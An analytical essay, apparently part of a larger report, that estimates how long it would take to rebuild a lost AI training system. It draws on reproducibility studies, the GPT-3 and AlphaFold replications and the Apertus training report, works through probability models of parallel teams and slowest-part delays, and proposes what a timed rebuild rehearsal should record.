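*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how people regain a skill after depending on AI for it. In the model, recovery takes 28.0 units of time with a retained relearning capacity of 0.25, which the paper associates with individuals, and 77.8 units with a capacity of 0.01, which it associates with institutions that have lost a skill. It recommends using training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep an institution's capacity above about 0.10. The time units are abstract, so converting them into days would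 require measuring a real recovery.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Meta succeeded 23 months after GPT-3's publication with a model called OPT-175B, while EleutherAI, an independent research group, had not succeeded by late 2022. The 23 months include any time before Meta started work, so they don't measure effort.

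DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, without trying to copy it. An organisation that only wants a capability back may therefore get it sooner by building a different model than by reproducing the original. But according to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers it needed, and had mainly not known how useful such a model would be.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another example. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. In both cases, active researchers did the copying while their field was advancing quickly, so these examples are better evidence about a rebuild that starts soon after a loss than about one that starts ten years later.

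### Three cases by what survives

How long a rebuild takes probably depends most on what people have to start from. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the studies beside it. It applies to one method or result and excludes long training runs.

| What survives | Closest evidence | What happened | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and software environment | Nadgir and colleagues; Storks and colleagues | 15 of 25 unaided reruns matched within three hours; students' setup took up to nearly 30 hours | Hours to days |
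| Data and papers | Gundersen and colleagues; Raff; PaperBench | 33% at least partly reproduced in 40 hours; half of Raff's dated successes took over 53.5 days | Weeks to months |
| Descriptions only | Copies of AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 | Close after seven months; matched after 23 months | Months to years, or never |

The people in the first row had to install the software themselves, so a team with a working environment might be faster. If some of the code is missing, the job falls between the first two rows. Gundersen and colleagues' 86% success rate with shared code belongs there, because they often had to write the missing parts.

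The evidence is weakest for the descriptions-only case. Gundersen and colleagues didn't try to reproduce papers whose data they couldn't get. The people who copied GPT-3 could still collect similar text, and Rethink Priorities concluded that data was not a serious obstacle for them because it cost much less than computing or skilled staff. That conclusion wouldn't apply to an organisation that had lost private records or millions of human ratings.

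Even public data can be hard to collect again. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apertus, an open language model, was trained on a Swiss supercomputer. During the project, large-scale web crawling from the computing centre set off alarms at internet providers because it looked like an attack. The centre risked having its addresses blocked, which would have cut off other scientists who used it.

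A large model also has to be retrained unless the trained model survives. The main run for the largest version of Apertus took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours. At 4,096 GPUs, the largest scale that Coles and colleagues mention, 6 million GPU hours would take 61 days without interruption. "Hours to days" is therefore a realistic estimate for getting old code to run or rebuilding a small model, but not for retraining a large one.

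### Ten parts that must all work

Suppose a lost system has ten parts, such as the data preparation, the network and the method for spreading work across computers, and works only if all ten do. If each part independently has a probability p of success within 40 hours, the probability for the whole system is p¹⁰. The table uses the two rates from Gundersen and colleagues (86% with code and data, 33% with data only) as if they applied to individual parts.

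| Chance per team | Teams per part | Chance that a part succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1 | 86% | 22% |
| 0.33 | 1 | 33% | 0.0015% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.33 | 7 | 94% | 54% |

A part with three teams fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.67³, or 30%. Each part therefore has a 70% chance of success, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 3%. Raising that chance to slightly better than even would take 70 teams, or seven per part.

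In practice, extra teams would help less than this because they would all read the same documents. Suppose that half of the parts depend on an unrecorded setting that nobody can guess, and that a team has a 66% chance with each of the others. A single team's chance per part still averages 33%. But the average chance that at least one of three teams gets a part right is only 48% (half of 1 − 0.34³), and the chance for all ten parts falls from 3% to 0.07%. No number of teams could raise it above 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

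Parts of the same system can also succeed or fail together, which raises the chance of rebuilding all of them. One careful engineer may have documented all ten parts, or nobody may have documented any. At the extreme, if all ten always succeed or fail together, a single set of teams would have a 33% chance instead of 0.0015%. Assuming independence therefore overestimates how much extra teams help, but may greatly underestimate the chance of rebuilding the whole system.

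The 86% is also very uncertain, since it comes from six successes in seven attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 99.6%. Raising both ends to the tenth power gives a range of 0.02% to 96% for ten parts. The rate also counts partial successes, and the team left experiments unfinished in all seven papers.

All of these figures are for a deadline of 40 hours per part. An organisation that badly needed its system back would keep working past the deadline, so most of the figures are little help in predicting whether it would eventually succeed.

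### The slowest part sets the date

If teams work on all ten parts at once and each part eventually succeeds, the system is ready when the last one is finished. The delay depends on how much the times vary. Raff's 90 dated successes had a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8, and a lognormal distribution can match both numbers. In this distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and

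mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

The ratio is 4.09, so σ = √(2 × ln 4.09), or about 1.68.

If each part has probability F(t) of being finished by day t, all ten are finished by then with probability F(t)¹⁰. This reaches 50% when F(t) is 0.5¹ᐟ¹⁰, or 93.3%, which corresponds to 1.50 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. The median finishing time for the slowest part is therefore 53.5 × exp(1.50 × 1.68), or about 660 days.

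| Parts in parallel | Median finish of the slowest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 days |
| 3 | 210 days |
| 5 | 360 days |
| 10 | 660 days |
| 20 | 1,140 days |

If a rebuild has ten parts, about half would be ready within two months, but the last would typically take nearly two years. The same model gives a 10% chance of finishing all ten within 210 days and a 10% chance of needing more than seven years.

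The result depends somewhat on the choice of distribution. A Weibull distribution fitted to the same median and mean gives about 800 days instead of 660. The lognormal distribution probably also overestimates how many papers take extremely long to reproduce. It puts the slowest of 90 papers at about 8.5 years, while the longest attempt Raff reported took 4.5 years.

A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes every part eventually succeeds. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of the papers he tried to reproduce. At that rate, ten independent parts would all succeed only about 1% of the time, and the 660 days would apply only to those cases. The data also come from one person working part-time, so ten people each working full-time on one part would probably take much less than 660 days.

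### The same calculation in working hours

DeepMind's hiring rule gives a rough alternative to Raff's calendar days. If "a few hundred hours" means a median of 300 hours per part, the estimate still needs σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. Storks and colleagues' 93 students provide a rough lower value. Their setup times ranged from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, a factor of about 30, which is 3.4 in natural logarithms. A sample of that size typically covers about five standard deviations, so σ would be at least 0.7 or so. Different parts would vary more, because this figure only measures differences between students working with the same few papers. Raff's σ of 1.68 may be too high because it includes his interruptions.

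| σ | Total work on ten parts | Slowest part | Slowest part, full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3,800 hours | 860 hours | 21 weeks |
| 1.0 | 4,900 hours | 1,340 hours | 34 weeks |
| 1.68 | 12,300 hours | 3,700 hours | 93 weeks |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the total is two to six person-years. A training run as long as Apertus's would add 13 weeks. If only data and papers survived, ten people could therefore expect to have a large system working again in eight months to two years, as long as no part proved impossible and the parts worked together on the first try.

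This estimate is rough, and its weakest assumption is the 300 hours, which comes from an interpretation of a job advertisement. Halving the median would halve every figure in the table but leave the training run unchanged. A system with two or three unusual parts would need far less time than one with ten.

### Fitting the parts together

The parts are unlikely to work together right away, as Apertus shows. The campaign began in early 2025 and took until that September to release the model, even though nobody had to recover a lost method. Coles and colleagues write that individual components of the computing system were already good enough for everyday use, but that running them together under a heavy load exposed problems that would have been hard to foresee.

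For example, the researchers had chosen an unusual activation function, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. With some versions of the software, the function's code was incompatible with the tool that compiles a model to run faster, so training couldn't start. Engineers had to write replacement code for the function to run on graphics processors. Testing the function alone could have shown that it gave correct answers without revealing the problem.

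Faults that the engineers thought they had fixed also returned when the team moved from the largest model, with 70 billion adjustable weights, to one with 8 billion. The smaller model processed text faster, so it read data from storage at a higher rate. A team that starts a rebuild with a small model to save money can therefore expect new faults when it changes the model's size, in either direction.

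Waiting for computers adds more time. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the language model of the same name, reports final reinforcement learning runs that lasted about five days, including at least a day lost to unstable machines. Comparing settings at an earlier stage required about 18 hours of training but took several days because the machines were unstable then too. Although the researchers were mostly applying a recipe they already had, they still had to run several experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning, because the best settings depend on the starting model. A rebuilt model will differ somewhat from the lost one, so even perfectly preserved settings might need adjustment.

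Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing to develop GPT-3, about four times the cost of the final training run. For OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, the estimate is $6 million, about three and a half times the cost of the final run. These estimates are very uncertain, but copying doesn't seem to have removed much of the trial and error. Epoch AI likewise notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from the leading companies' published work.

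### Corrections that can't be multiplied

Most of the measurements were made under conditions that differ from those of a rebuild in several ways. The table shows whether each difference would raise or lower an estimate.

| Change in conditions | Active hours | Calendar time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know the code | Up | Up | METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on short tasks |
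| No AI help | Probably up | Probably up | Unaided reruns took 2.11 times as long in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment |
| Full-time instead of part-time work | Slightly down | Down | Raff's dates include long interruptions |
| Complete instead of partial success | Up | Up | PaperBench's experts earned only 8.9% of the credit for matching results |
| Queues and faults on shared computers | Slightly up | Up | Olmo 3's final runs lost at least one day in five |
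| Joining the parts together | Up | Up | Apertus needed repairs to components that had worked separately |

Multiplying these effects would count some hours twice, because Nadgir and colleagues' evaluators saved time with AI mostly on the work that newcomers have to do. For a job that takes 40 hours for someone who knows the code and has AI help, multiplying gives 844 hours if a newcomer needs ten times as long and working without AI takes 2.11 times as long again (40 × 10 × 2.11). METR's comparison also suggests that being new to the code may add a fixed number of hours rather than multiply the total.

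Some starting figures already include corrections for unfamiliarity with the paper and the lack of AI help. DeepMind's figure of a few hundred hours was for applicants working on other people's papers in 2022, when AI could write far less code than it can now. Adding full corrections to that figure would count both factors twice.

Multiplying the corrections also hides how uncertain the result is. Suppose each of the six could be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, many will cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of 2 to the power of √6, or about 5.5. If they are all in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 64. The errors could well be in the same direction here, because an inexperienced team would be slower to learn the code, lose more from not having AI and waste more computing time. It is safer to estimate reading, coding, debugging,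 waiting and integration separately, and apply each correction only to the hours it affects.

### Adding people to a late rebuild

Hiring more people may not help an organisation that has fallen behind. Software engineers have a rule of thumb, called Brooks's law after the computer scientist Fred Brooks, that adding people to a late project makes it later. New staff have to learn the system, they take up the time of people who already know it, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs who might need to coordinate from 45 to 190.

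Suppose ten people have four weeks of work left, or 1,600 hours. Five newcomers join, and each spends two weeks learning before contributing and takes up 40 hours of colleagues' time, which raises the total to 1,800 hours. The team finishes after 3.7 weeks, so adding five people saves less than two days. If the newcomers had joined with only two weeks of work left, they would have delayed the finish by almost two days.

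Extra people are most useful at the start of a rebuild, when they can take separate parts or make independent attempts at the same one. They can do little to speed up a three-month training run or a bug fix that requires one person to trace the problem through the whole system. The organisation also has to notice early that it needs them, which is difficult because, as Rahtz found, even a pessimistic estimate of this kind of work can be far too short.

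### Reasons the estimate could be too high

The best argument that a rebuild would go faster is that few organisations would lose everything at once. Someone who worked on the old system can often answer in minutes a question that would hold up a newcomer for days. Even one such person could fill the gaps in the documents that all teams share, and which make extra teams so ineffective.

Much of a modern training system also consists of standard methods that have good public libraries. The Apertus team built its training code on Nvidia's Megatron-LM library and added the parts it needed. Rethink Priorities ranks open-source training tools among the three biggest factors that sped up the development of models like GPT-3. If eight of the ten parts are available this way, the slowest-part calculation should use only the other two. With Raff's data, the median time to finish would then be about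 130 days instead of 660.

Knowing that a system once worked also helps people rebuild it. Epoch AI points out that several other companies produced similar models within months after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Rethink Priorities estimates that if the research behind GPT-3 had never been published, someone else would have built a comparable model or found the trends it was based on after about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If that is right, well-equipped experts can sometimes reinvent a method in less time than the slowest-part calculation gives.

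### Reasons it could be too low

Most of the experiments behind the estimate were small, and Raff could not reproduce any of the ten papers that needed a cluster. Large systems have problems that don't exist at a small scale, as the Apertus engineers found.

The papers were also better than average, or at least better known. Those in Gundersen and colleagues' sample had from just under 300 to over 34,000 citations. Other researchers had built on these methods for years, corrected misunderstandings and written their own versions. But a company's internal notes on a training method may have had only five readers, all of whom could ask the person who wrote them.

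Documents also leave out what their intended readers already know. A training recipe from 2026 may describe its learning-rate schedule only as "standard", which is enough for a specialist in 2026. Someone reading it 15 years later, after AI systems have done most of this work, may not know what was standard. Rethink Priorities estimates that a team developing a model like GPT-3 needs at least two years of collective experience with models that have billions of weights. If nobody has that experience any more, people will have to acquire it during the rebuild, and none of the timed studies includes the time that would take.

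Money can partly make up for a lack of skill. Rethink Priorities estimates that replicating GPT-3 on a computing budget of about $2 million would take staff and hardware found only at the top three to seven AI laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could manage it, because they could afford more failed runs. The $10 million estimate still assumes some recent experience.

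The reasons to expect a faster rebuild seem stronger for a system that was lost recently and made of standard parts, so eight months may be an overestimate. For an unusual system that nobody has worked on by hand for a decade, even two years might not be enough.

### What a timed rebuild should record

A rehearsal could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. An organisation would choose part of a training system, withhold its code, and ask people who hadn't worked on it to rebuild it without AI. Raff has asked researchers to record the time they spend on reproductions, and argues that time is a more objective measure than a verdict of success or failure.

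Some features of Nadgir and colleagues' experiment would be worth copying, such as the random order of tasks and the questionnaire that evaluators filled in after every session. The researchers also included two papers that earlier replicators had not been able to reproduce perfectly. This is useful because a rehearsal that uses only parts known to be recoverable can't measure how often people fail.

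| What to record | What it would replace |
|---|---|
| Which code, data, documents and software each team received | Assigning studies to the three cases by judgement |
| Each person's experience, knowledge of the system and recent use of AI | A single correction for unfamiliarity or lack of AI |
| Active hours, calendar dates and machine time, each kept separately | Converting Raff's days or DeepMind's rule into working hours |
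| Time spent waiting for computers, and the reason | A general allowance for queues and faults |
| The date and reason for stopping, for every failed attempt | Raff's guess of 218.8 days for each failure |
| Progress towards the original results after 40, 80, 160 and 320 hours | Extrapolating from partial scores or a single time cap |
| Each obstacle, how long it lasted and which missing fact or skill caused it | The assumption that teams fail independently |
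| Hours spent joining parts that already worked separately | An unmeasured allowance for integration |
| Every question to former staff, and the time the answer saved | The unknown value of having insiders |
| Hours spent checking the finished system | The assumption that a team knows when it has succeeded |

At least two teams should attempt each part without talking to each other. If they get stuck on the same missing setting, hiring a third team would probably be a waste, and the organisation should write the setting down while somebody still knows it. If they get stuck in different places, more teams would help.

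Having three teams work on each of three parts, with a limit of 320 hours per attempt, would take at most 2,880 hours. That is not much more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts METR used to estimate its first time horizons. The organisation should then have one team join the three parts and train a model with them, and record those hours separately because this stage has been measured least.
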